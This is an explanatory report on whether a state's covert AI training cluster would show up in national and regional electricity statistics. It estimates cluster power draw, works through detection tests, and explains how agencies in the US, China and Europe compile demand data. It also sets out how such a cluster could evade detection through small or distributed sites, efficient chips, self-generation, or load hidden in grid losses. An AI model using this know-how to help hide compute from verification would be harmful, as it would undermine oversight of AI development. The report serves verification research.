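# Can a covert AI cluster's electricity use be detected in national and regional demand statistics?

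## Why look for a hidden AI cluster in electricity figures?

Training a frontier AI model takes enough electricity to run thousands of specialized chips for months. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the computation used for training and require states to account for the chips on their territory. A state might declare most of its chips and hold some back. A covert cluster is a set of AI chips, at one or more sites, that a state runs without declaring it under such an agreement. The inspector is the rival state or international body that checks compliance. Nearly every country publishes figures on its electricity use, and a big enough cluster ought to raise them. Statistical analysis is needed to determine whether an inspector could notice the rise.

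The agreements are still proposals, but the subject has reached heads of government. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected expert views on new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting. Two months later Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argued that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by making each country more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

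### What the agreements would limit

The proposals measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of which a training run consists. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, by the figure that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) give in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence postponed, sets its ceiling below that. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors it above 10²². The draft also forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent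 is an amount of computing capacity equal to one of them. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Other proposals would allow more computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which name a threshold. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁵ FLOP.

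What electricity data could reveal depends on where the compute ceiling is set. Scher and colleagues put the speed of one H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and 10,000 chips in a little over a day. An event that short will not show up in monthly or yearly statistics. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the same 100,000 chips for nearly four months, long enough to have some effect on annual consumption. Under the stricter draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, electricity figures could therefore at best expose a cluster that keeps running, not the forbidden run itself.

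### Why undeclared clusters are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping declared facilities within the rules, preventing the diversion of newly made chips, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They argue that as the permitted amount of compute falls, the search for hidden capacity fails first. Inspectors can monitor declared chips individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. New chips come from a handful of factories. Hidden facilities have no comparable point of control, and the smaller they are, the more ordinary buildings there are that look like them. They judge that an inspector could still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the 10,000 figure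 rests on a single open-source analysis, so it is a rough guide, not a physical limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), splits verification into four subgoals, one of which is to establish that no undeclared large clusters exist. The paper explains that a state intending to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. The whole regime therefore catches a violation about as often as its weakest part does, leaving aside a state that spreads small violations over several parts.

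The chips for a covert cluster probably exist. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### The case for watching power, and the case against

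Wasil and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea. They class energy monitoring among "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the suspect's permission. The monitoring could be passive, using grid data that spies obtain, or active, using devices that measure the grid. A state could estimate a data center's computing capacity from the energy reaching it, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. This is the closest their account comes to a search of national statistics, but the analogy is loose because an inflated growth rate distorts figures for a whole economy, while a cluster is a single customer.

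Scher and colleagues argue that a large AI cluster's power use could reveal it. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Such a site needs heavy transmission lines, which satellites can see, and inspectors could then visit every place with unusual power use, including aluminum smelters. Electricity data are also less sensitive than most intelligence, so states might share them more readily. The draft rates power monitoring "very useful" for international verification at 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and gives it no rating at 1,000 or below. It rates monitoring only "somewhat useful" for a government collecting chips within its own borders, presumably because that government can demand sales records and send in the police.

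Aaron Scher had been more doubtful in an earlier paper with Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They list power grid analysis among the tools of intelligence agencies and estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, but they argue that it is better to track chips than data centers. If a state can train one model across many sites, each site may hold only 5,000 chips and draw some 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centers worldwide already exceeded 10 MW. Chips' computation per watt was also growing about 1.6-fold a year, and at that pace a cluster of fixed capacity would need only a quarter of the electricity after three years. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the favorable rating starts at 10,000 chips on one site and the unfavorable argument concerns sites with 5,000.

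Baker and colleagues would use power meters inside known AI data centers to help estimate how much computing the chips do. Their scheme accounts for the use of AI chips rather than electricity in general, because electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean intruding on much more of the economy. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these other uses also make it hard for a utility to identify a cluster. A cluster draws a high, flat load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A utility can see that a customer draws a steady 10 MW without being able to tell what the customer is doing. Power monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, and it misses a site that generates its own electricity.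 Even so, five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring. They value it as a supplement to aerial and satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual electricity use.

Most of this discussion concerns a particular site, line or customer. National or provincial totals are cruder evidence because they combine the cluster's demand with that of every factory, shop and air conditioner in the territory. The cluster's load has to stand out against the fluctuations in all that other demand, and even a clear excess doesn't show where the cluster is. But the totals include places that nobody has thought to photograph, provided the cluster draws on the public grid and the statisticians report honestly.

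### Three observers

How much an analyst can learn from electricity data depends on which data they can get. Published statistics give totals for a country or province by month or year, sometimes divided among industry, services and households. An analyst can study them from another continent, without special access or an agreement.

Grid-operator records show an inspector far more than national or regional statistics do, including the load at individual substations and perhaps the hourly consumption of individual large customers. A 100 MW load stands out in those records, so the inspector's main task is to find out what it is for. But the inspector can get the records only if someone hands them over or steals them.

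The grid operator would almost certainly notice a cluster drawing hundreds of megawatts from its network, because it must keep generation and consumption in balance from moment to moment, and it approves and builds the connections of large users. But the operator answers to the government that is hiding the cluster, so an inspector would learn what it knows only through an agreement, a leak or a spy.

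The analyst's position comes first in what follows, because it is the one that every inspector can count on having.

### From megawatts to a test

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers describe clusters by their power, in megawatts (MW), while annual statistics record energy, usually in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site's annual energy use is its average load, the power it draws averaged over the year, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. An average load of 100 MW therefore comes to 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 TWh.

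A region is any province, state or grid area with its own demand statistics. Its electricity demand changes every year for ordinary reasons, such as a hot summer, which raises it, or a recession, which lowers it. Analysts correct for the weather by estimating what demand would have been in a year of typical weather (weather normalization), and they also allow for economic activity and the long-run trend. The residual is the part of the change that they still cannot explain. It includes the electricity used by any new covert cluster, along with errors in the model and the statistics.

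The standard deviation of the residual measures how large those unexplained changes usually are. The detection ratio is the hidden load's annual energy divided by this standard deviation. When the ratio is well below 1, the cluster uses much less energy than the region's typical unexplained change.

To turn this into a test, the analyst sets a limit in advance and raises an alarm whenever the residual exceeds it. The false-alarm rate is how often the test raises an alarm when there is no hidden load, and the detection probability is how often it raises one when there is. Neither figure means much without the other, since a test that always raised an alarm would detect every hidden load. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of simulated training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter at the facility.

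Take an invented region that uses 100 TWh a year and whose residual has a standard deviation of 1%, or 1 TWh. Suppose that the residuals follow the normal bell curve around zero. For a false-alarm rate of 5% the limit must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and for 1% it must lie 2.326 above. A hidden load shifts the whole curve upward by the detection ratio, so that

detection probability = Φ(detection ratio − limit),

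where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a cluster that runs throughout the year and was absent the year before, the results are these:

| Average load | Annual energy | Detection ratio | Detection probability at 5% false alarms | Detection probability at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.88 TWh | 0.88 | 22% | 7% |
| 300 MW | 2.63 TWh | 2.63 | 84% | 62% |
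| 500 MW | 4.38 TWh | 4.38 | over 99% | 98% |

The size of the region matters as much as the size of the cluster. If the 300 MW cluster is in a region that uses 1,000 TWh a year, with the same 1% residual, the detection ratio drops to 0.26. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then raises an alarm in 8% of cases, only slightly more often than the 5% expected if there were no cluster.

An analyst who tests 30 regions every year at the 5% false-alarm rate should expect one or two false alarms a year in a country with no covert cluster. If the regions' residuals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 79%. A stricter limit reduces the number of false alarms, with the tradeoff shown in the last column.

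Timing weakens the test further, because the test looks for a change in demand. If a cluster starts up at full power in the middle of a year, demand rises by half the cluster's annual consumption that year and by the other half the next, so both increases are smaller than the table assumes. By the third year, the load is part of the region's normal consumption and no longer shows up in a year-on-year comparison.

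## How much electricity would a hidden cluster use?

A hidden cluster's power draw depends on how many chips a state could hide and on the hardware, since two clusters with the same computing capacity can differ several-fold in power use. Published estimates of how many chips a state could hide range from a few hundred thousand to a few million H100-equivalents. On present hardware, these would draw from a few hundred to several thousand megawatts.

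### From chips to terawatt-hours

At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW. But the chips sit in servers, alongside ordinary processors, storage and network switches that also need power. Epoch AI therefore estimates a cluster's peak demand by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82, which gives about 127 MW for 100,000 H100s. The ratio comes from Nvidia's specifications for the DGX H100, a server that holds eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart used the datasheet for the same server, which is why their figure of 130 MW is almost identical. Both figures are for IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment.

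The building needs more than that because it also has to cool the equipment, and some electricity is lost before reaching it. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers and puts their total power 20% to 50% above their IT power. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total capacity, a difference of 30%. With 30% added, the 100,000 chips need a site of about 165 MW.

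No site runs at full capacity all year. Because of idle time and maintenance, these data centers typically average 60% to 80% of it. Taking 70%, the average load comes to 116 MW, and the whole chain is

100,000 chips × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.30 × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.0 TWh a year.

The lowest values for both cooling and utilization give 0.8 TWh, and the highest give 1.3 TWh. Multiplying Scher and Thiergart's 130 MW by the 8,760 hours in a year, without correcting for either, gives 1.14 TWh. This is within the range because cooling raises the total by roughly as much as idle time lowers it. A cluster's IT power is therefore a fair estimate of its average load, and the figures below treat the two as equal. A state with few hidden chips would have good reason to keep them busier than a commercial operator does, and at 90% of capacity the same cluster would use 1.3 TWh. Spreading the chips over several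 sites would also increase electricity use by the overhead factor of distributed training.

A chip can draw power while waiting for data, so the share of its power capacity that a site uses can differ from the share of top speed at which its chips compute. Companies rarely publish how close their chips come to top speed, but Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example for training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months at full speed. At 40%, it would take 289 days and, at 130 MW, use about 0.9 TWh, as much as a 100 MW load uses in a year.

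### Newer chips, and Chinese ones

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, and newer chips need fewer watts to provide it. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a profile of a Meta data center, gives a capacity of 151,000 H100-equivalents on 133 MW of IT power, or about 880 watts each. At that rate, Scher and Thiergart's cluster would need 88 MW instead of 130 MW.

The growth in computing per megawatt is easiest to follow at a Google site in Nebraska, because its buildings all have the same power supply. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first building opened in April 2024 with 40,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. The second added 48,000 on another 79 MW, and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, added 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth building in 2028, with 304,000 and 401,000. If the projection holds, the fifth building will have ten times as much computing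 as the first on the same 79 MW, a little over four years later. That is an increase of about 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.6-fold that Scher and Thiergart reported. In the fifth building, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 20 MW.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW, or 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, which is 2.4 times the figure for Eagle Mountain. The building due in early 2028 would add only 37,000 H100-equivalents for a further 135 MW, so the projection for Horinger does not show the improvement expected at Omaha. An inspector estimating the electricity use of a covert Chinese cluster therefore has to guess whether it runs on Huawei chips or smuggled ones.

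| Hardware or site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Watts per H100-equivalent | IT power for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 servers | – | – | 1,275 | 127 MW |
| Google Omaha, April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 1,980 | 198 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1,190 | 119 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 440 | 44 MW |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 151,000 | 133 MW | 880 | 88 MW |
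| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 850 | 85 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,270 | 127 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2,100 | 210 MW |

Epoch AI has no meter readings from these companies, so it estimates power from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and at Omaha and Horinger partly from the cooling equipment. Individual estimates could be well off, but even considerable error would not eliminate the gap between 440 and 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Because the gap is so wide, a site's computing capacity is hard to estimate from its power use without knowing what hardware it contains. An average load of 500 MW could supply 390,000 H100s, 570,000 H100-equivalents of the kind Meta has at Eagle Mountain, or 240,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips.

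### How much computing could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from production figures that about a million chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of them to China in general and 3.4 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller firms and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of these too. They treat the remaining million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster that big would require one party to have collected every missing chip.

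This limit is approximate. It could be too low, because a government that can give orders to its own companies could hide chips even if their owners are known, and Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15% of the world total. For any single state, the limit is probably too high, since the missing million is a worldwide figure and no one state is likely to hold all of it. The number also depends on a judgment about how much more could be traced.

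*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the American side carries out the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that inspectors find the cluster afterwards.

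Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers that use the output of whole power plants, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would look for the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The article adds that a cautious planner should assume the other side is using the missing 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

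These percentages yield large numbers because the scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median estimate is about 0.75% of that stock, or 1.5 million, while 1.5% would be 3 million. In the scenario's story, the covert project has 500,000. At 0.75% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the hidden cluster would have about 150,000. The estimate therefore depends as much on a forecast of how fast the world will build chips as on a judgment about how well a state can hide them, and an agreement signed earlier would leave fewer chips to hide.

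Estimates of chip smuggling offer a check on the scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Smuggled chips have escaped American export controls, but they are not necessarily in a covert cluster, and many presumably do ordinary commercial work in data centers that China would declare. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Plan A's percentages are too low, even though the bottom of its range is above 1.4% of the 20.2 million chips in the world count. It does show that large numbers of chips can change hands without the exporting country knowing where they went.

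The next table converts these estimates into average load. The smuggled chips had arrived by the end of 2025 and came from abroad, so the table leaves out newer and Chinese hardware for them.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | On H100 servers | On Omaha's projected 2028 hardware | On Huawei's Horinger hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the Plan A story | 500,000 | 640 MW | 220 MW | 1,050 MW |
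| Smuggled into China through 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 840 MW | – | – |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit | 1,000,000 | 1,270 MW | 440 MW | 2,100 MW |
| Plan A median, before detection | 1,500,000 | 1,910 MW | 660 MW | 3,150 MW |

If the hidden chips are foreign, the 2028 hardware column is probably more accurate for Plan A's median than the H100 column, because a state that starts diverting chips a year before a deal at the end of the decade will mostly get recent models. If the state has to rely on its own industry, and Huawei's efficiency does not improve, the load could be almost five times as high.

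At the upper end, a covert cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents on one site would exceed the computing capacity of the largest known data center, Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million. On H100 servers, it would also need nearly twice the power of New Carlisle, the largest known data center by IT power, which draws 1,037 MW. A state would surely prefer to divide a cluster of this size among several sites.

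### What share of demand is that?

The table below compares four loads with annual electricity demand in places of different size. The annual totals are rounded approximations for 2024 or 2025, whereas an inspector would use the exact official figures. Countries also differ in what they count as demand. This imprecision hardly matters for a first comparison, because a 10% error in a total would change a share of 0.042% only to 0.038% or 0.047%.

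| Country or region | Approximate annual demand | 100 MW (0.88 TWh) | 300 MW (2.63 TWh) | 500 MW (4.38 TWh) | 2,000 MW (17.5 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,400 TWh | 0.008% | 0.025% | 0.042% | 0.17% |
| United States | 4,200 TWh | 0.021% | 0.063% | 0.10% | 0.42% |
| India | 1,700 TWh | 0.052% | 0.15% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| Guangdong (China) | 900 TWh | 0.10% | 0.29% | 0.49% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 500 TWh | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.88% | 3.5% |
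| Texas (United States) | 500 TWh | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.88% | 3.5% |
| Hainan (China) | 50 TWh | 1.8% | 5.3% | 8.8% | 35% |
| Ireland | 32 TWh | 2.7% | 8.2% | 14% | 55% |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 4.4% | 13% | 22% | 88% |

Epoch AI (2025) provides a rough check on the table's two largest totals. It equates 30 GW with 2.5% of China's average load, which implies annual demand of about 10,500 TWh and agrees with the table. It also equates 30 GW with 5% of average US load, which implies a total about a quarter higher than the table's. Using the table's total, 30 GW would be a little over 6% of US load.

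A 500 MW cluster would take up about 500 times as large a share of electricity demand in Iceland as in China. A 2,000 MW cluster would nearly double Iceland's consumption, which would be noticeable even without statistics, but would add less than 0.2% to China's. Whether such a small increase can be detected depends on how much demand varies from year to year for other reasons, but the countries with the most chips to hide also have the highest total demand.

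A cluster is easier to detect in provincial figures than in national ones, especially in a province that uses little electricity. A 500 MW cluster would use 0.042% of China's electricity, 0.49% of Guangdong's or 8.8% of Hainan's. More efficient chips would make a cluster with the same computing power harder to detect in any region. Plan A's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, placed entirely in Guangdong, would use 1.9% of the province's electricity if the chips were H100s, and about 0.6% with the hardware that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028.

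## How are national and provincial electricity figures made, and how far can they be trusted?

Utilities and statistical offices build national demand figures from meter readings at power stations, borders and customers' premises. They add up the readings, estimate whatever is missing and sort the result into categories. A covert cluster's electricity might be included in the right total but put in the wrong category, counted as losses, or left out of the tables entirely. An inspector has to know which figures to examine in each case and how large their errors usually are.

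### From the power station to the table

The meter at a generator's terminals records gross generation. The power station uses part of that output to run its own pumps, fans and fuel-handling equipment, and the remainder is net generation. The electricity then travels over high-voltage lines, sometimes across a border where meters record the flow, and through local distribution networks. Lines and transformers lose some of it as heat. The customer's meter records what arrives, and the utility bills for it, adds up its sales by type of customer and reports the totals to a statistical office.

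Apart from what batteries and pumped-storage plants hold, a grid stores no electricity, so the flows over a year have to balance:

generation + imports = use + exports + losses + statistical difference.

The statistical difference is the gap between recorded supply and recorded use that remains after allowing for losses. With perfect data it would be zero.

The figures for generation at large plants and flows across borders are the most reliable, because operators meter them directly. Utilities also meter most consumption, but the statistical office collects the figures through surveys and often needs a model to divide the total among sectors. Nobody meters losses directly. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Network Losses (gWh)* defines them as the energy supplied to a network minus metered consumption, so they include stolen electricity as well as energy lost as heat.

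The International Energy Agency (IEA) compiles energy statistics from governments around the world. Its *Electricity information* (2026) defines "calculated" consumption as supply minus losses, and "observed" consumption as the figure from surveys of users. The statistical difference is the calculated figure minus the observed one, so its accuracy depends on the estimate of losses. Spain's government, for example, estimates its losses, and if the estimate is 1 TWh too low, the statistical difference will be 1 TWh too high.

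The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) no longer separates losses from unaccounted-for electricity in its main table. It adds generation and imports, subtracts exports and end use, and labels the remainder "losses and unaccounted for" (*Monthly Energy Review*, 2025). In an older diagram, the EIA assumed that losses were 7% of gross generation and attributed the rest of the remainder to mismatches between its surveys and to other errors. For 2024, that rule would give losses of more than 300 TWh, but the whole remainder was about 220 TWh, so the unaccounted-for part would be negative.

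### Electricity that bypasses the utility

Some businesses generate electricity wholly or partly for their own use, in support of some other activity. The IEA's *World Energy Balances* (2025) calls them autoproducers. A data center with its own gas turbines would be one. In the US figures, most of this electricity appears as "direct use", which came to 136 TWh in 2024, an average of 15,500 MW.

That number is partly an extrapolation. The EIA takes the share of commercial and industrial generation that went to direct use in its latest annual survey and applies it to newer generation data. For 2024 it used the 2023 share. If a new AI site had generated all its own power in 2024 and reported it, the EIA would have counted about 89% of that power as direct use. The other 11% would have ended up in the unexplained remainder unless the site had sold it.

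Every US power plant of 1 MW or more must report to the EIA. A plant that could supply a 100 MW cluster is far above that threshold, but the rule still depends on the owner filing the form. *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants mandatory reporting for data centers, describes how xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee before the grid connection was complete. Outsiders found out from flights that civil-society groups had commissioned. The case concerns missing permits rather than missing EIA reports, but it shows that a large private power supply can run for a while before the public knows of it.

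Rooftop solar panels cause a different error. They are mostly too small for the EIA's plant survey, so the agency estimates their output in a separate series. The IEA has estimated American autoproducers' solar output by multiplying the panels' capacity by 12%, a typical ratio of average to maximum output. For 50,000 MW of panels, using 13% instead would raise the estimate of average generation by 500 MW, as much as a large covert cluster draws. Panels also reduce what their owners buy from the grid, so where rooftop solar is growing fast, an analyst who looks only at grid sales could miss a rise in consumption.

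If a customer steals electricity, or a utility leaves a customer out of its sales returns, the power station still meters the generation. Supply rises but recorded use does not, so the missing energy appears in the losses or the statistical difference.

### How the main statistical bodies count demand

The EIA calculates US electricity demand mainly from utilities' sales. According to the EIA's *Technical notes*, each month it surveys about 500 of the largest utilities, along with the competitive suppliers in deregulated states, and uses a regression to estimate sales by the rest. Once a year it surveys all of the roughly 3,300 companies and scales the monthly figures to match. Data on generation come from a separate survey of power plants. Since different companies report sales and generation, a sudden change in the gap between the two would be worth investigating.

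China's electricity consumption total comes from its National Energy Administration. Under its 2018 reporting rules for the energy industry (*能源行业监测统计调查制度*), the two main grid companies, State Grid and Southern Grid, send it daily and monthly reports. The administration put consumption in 2025 at 10,368.2 TWh (China Information News, 2026). The published figures for agriculture, industry, services and households add up to exactly that total, with no line for losses.

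The sector figures probably include losses, and Shanghai's accounts also suggest this. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026), the city used 208.9 TWh in 2025, generated 109.1 TWh and received 99.8 TWh from elsewhere. Use equals supply to the last published digit, leaving no room for a separate loss item. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's glossary, *主要统计指标解释*, also counts energy lost in transport and distribution as part of total energy consumption. If officials calculate a province's use from its supply, the total helps an inspector by including unbilled electricity, though some sector's figure has to absorb the excess.

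The National Bureau of Statistics of China counts generation and publishes two quite different totals. Its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives 10,575 TWh for 2025. The monthly series, in its *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026), adds up to only 9,716 TWh because it covers only industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. The difference is 859 TWh, or an average of 98,000 MW. The growth rates also differ, at 4.8% for the full total and 2.2% for the monthly series. Applying these two rates to the previous year's full generation gives results about 260 TWh apart, or an average of 30,000 MW.

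Many of the missing producers are small solar installations, according to *China Methodology* (2026), which explains how the energy think tank Ember adjusts the Chinese data. More firms enter the bureau's sample over time, and the bureau calculates each growth rate on the newer, fuller sample, so its growth rates do not match the levels it published a year earlier. Ember works backward from the growth rates to correct the old levels, then scales the results to annual figures with better coverage.

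Provinces compile their own energy accounts. For example, the Yunnan Provincial Bureau of Statistics' *云南省能源统计报表制度* (2020) includes forms for an annual energy balance and for energy consumption by industry. Provincial balances have an extra source of error because each transfer of electricity between provinces has to match in both provinces' accounts.

Europe has two sets of figures for the same electricity. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects annual data from national governments. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, publishes hourly load, which the operators calculate from generation, storage and cross-border flows. ENTSO-E's load includes grid losses but Eurostat's final consumption does not, so the totals differ even when both are correct.

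The IEA's country notes show how much judgment goes into such data. Until 2022, Slovenia put all electricity it could not assign to a sector under commercial and public services. Recorded electricity use in British mining and quarrying fell in 2017 because the dataset omitted one company. In the United States, the figures for each sector come from a forecasting model that relies partly on the monetary value of output. For 2016, they showed a 17% fall in the iron and steel industry's electricity use, although steel production in electric furnaces rose by 6% that year.

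The IEA puts the data from all these countries into a common format, but it gets most of the data from their governments. So an inspector who finds the same total in an IEA table and a national yearbook has only one piece of evidence. For some countries outside the OECD, the IEA attaches codes that separate observed values from its own estimates. Those estimates can't reveal a load that the IEA's staff didn't know about.

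### How large are the gaps?

For the United States in 2024, the EIA's figures give

4,304 TWh generated + 33 imported − 19 exported − 3,962 sold − 136 direct use = 220 TWh.

That averages about 25,000 MW that left the power stations without reaching a recorded user. Most of it is lost as heat in the wires.

The generation and consumption totals from China's two agencies differ by 207 TWh for 2025, before adjusting for foreign trade in electricity, which is small. The agencies may count different sets of power plants, which is a more likely cause than grid losses. Ember notes that the China Electricity Council, an industry body, consistently reports less thermal generation than the statistics bureau does in its annual data. Grid losses in the usual sense can't explain the gap, because they come to roughly 4% to 5% of the electricity carried, or more than 400 TWh, and the consumption total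 seems to include them already.

The table compares these two figures with rough ones for Germany and for India, where losses are high and include a good deal of theft. The German and Indian rows cover only losses, calculated by applying assumed rates of about 5% and 17% to the rounded demand totals used earlier.

| Country | Gap or loss | As average load | Share of the gap that a 500 MW cluster would make up |
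|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (losses and unaccounted for) | 220 TWh | 25,100 MW | 2.0% |
| China, 2025 (generation minus consumption) | 207 TWh | 23,600 MW | 2.1% |
| India (losses, approximate) | 290 TWh | 33,000 MW | 1.5% |
| Germany (losses, approximate) | 25 TWh | 2,900 MW | 18% |

In three of the four countries, the gap is about 50 times the consumption of a 500 MW cluster, or more. But an inspector could subtract a gap that stayed the same from year to year, so how well it hides a cluster depends on how much it changes. In the United States, an unbilled 500 MW cluster would raise the loss rate by a tenth of a percentage point, from 5.1% to 5.2%. It would add about a quarter of a point in India and nearly 0.9 points in Germany. The German rise would call for an explanation, but an Indian utility could easily shift its losses by more than a quarter of a point in a year by replacing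 faulty meters or cracking down on theft.

In a very small country, even high losses leave little room to hide a cluster. Albania's net generation was 7.47 TWh in 2025, according to *Balance of electric power, 2025*, a summary from the national statistical institute, INSTAT. Adding the 3.38 TWh of imports and subtracting the 2.50 TWh of exports reported in INSTAT's fuller *Balance of Electric Power 2025* gives the published supply of 8.35 TWh, an average of 950 MW. Even if a fifth of that were lost before reaching customers, losses would average only 190 MW, so an unbilled 500 MW cluster could not pass for losses.

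### How much electricity do data centers use?

Reliable figures for data centers alone would be more useful to an inspector than total demand, because the inspector could compare them with the declared sites' consumption and ignore smelters and air conditioners. Few such figures exist, and the estimates used instead vary widely.

*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) reports that published estimates of the world's data-center electricity consumption in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference of about 1,000 TWh equals an average load of 115,000 MW, or 230 clusters of 500 MW each. The estimates vary this much even though data centers are an ordinary commercial industry and most of the larger buildings are not secret.

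Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the two ways of making an estimate. In the "bottom-up" method, analysts count servers or racks and multiply by assumed power, utilization and cooling. Errors in these assumptions multiply too, and the plausible ranges are wide. Utilization ranges from under 10% to nearly 100%, and total building power can be from 1.1 to more than 2 times the power of the computing equipment. Two analysts who agree on the number of servers but assume 20% and 60% utilization could reach very different estimates, though the difference would be less than a factor of three because idle servers also draw power. The method also depends on companies' own reports, and some companies have reason to understate their figures.

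"Top-down" estimates are attempts to isolate data centers' share of metered electricity use. The meter readings are reliable, but the electricity users are poorly categorized. Official statistics usually group data centers with other information businesses or with the commercial sector as a whole. The IEA counts them under commercial and public services, along with shops, schools and hospitals. Many smaller data centers also share a building and a meter with other users. The EIA acknowledges that the line between commercial and industrial customers has always been "somewhat nebulous", because power companies lack complete information about their customers.

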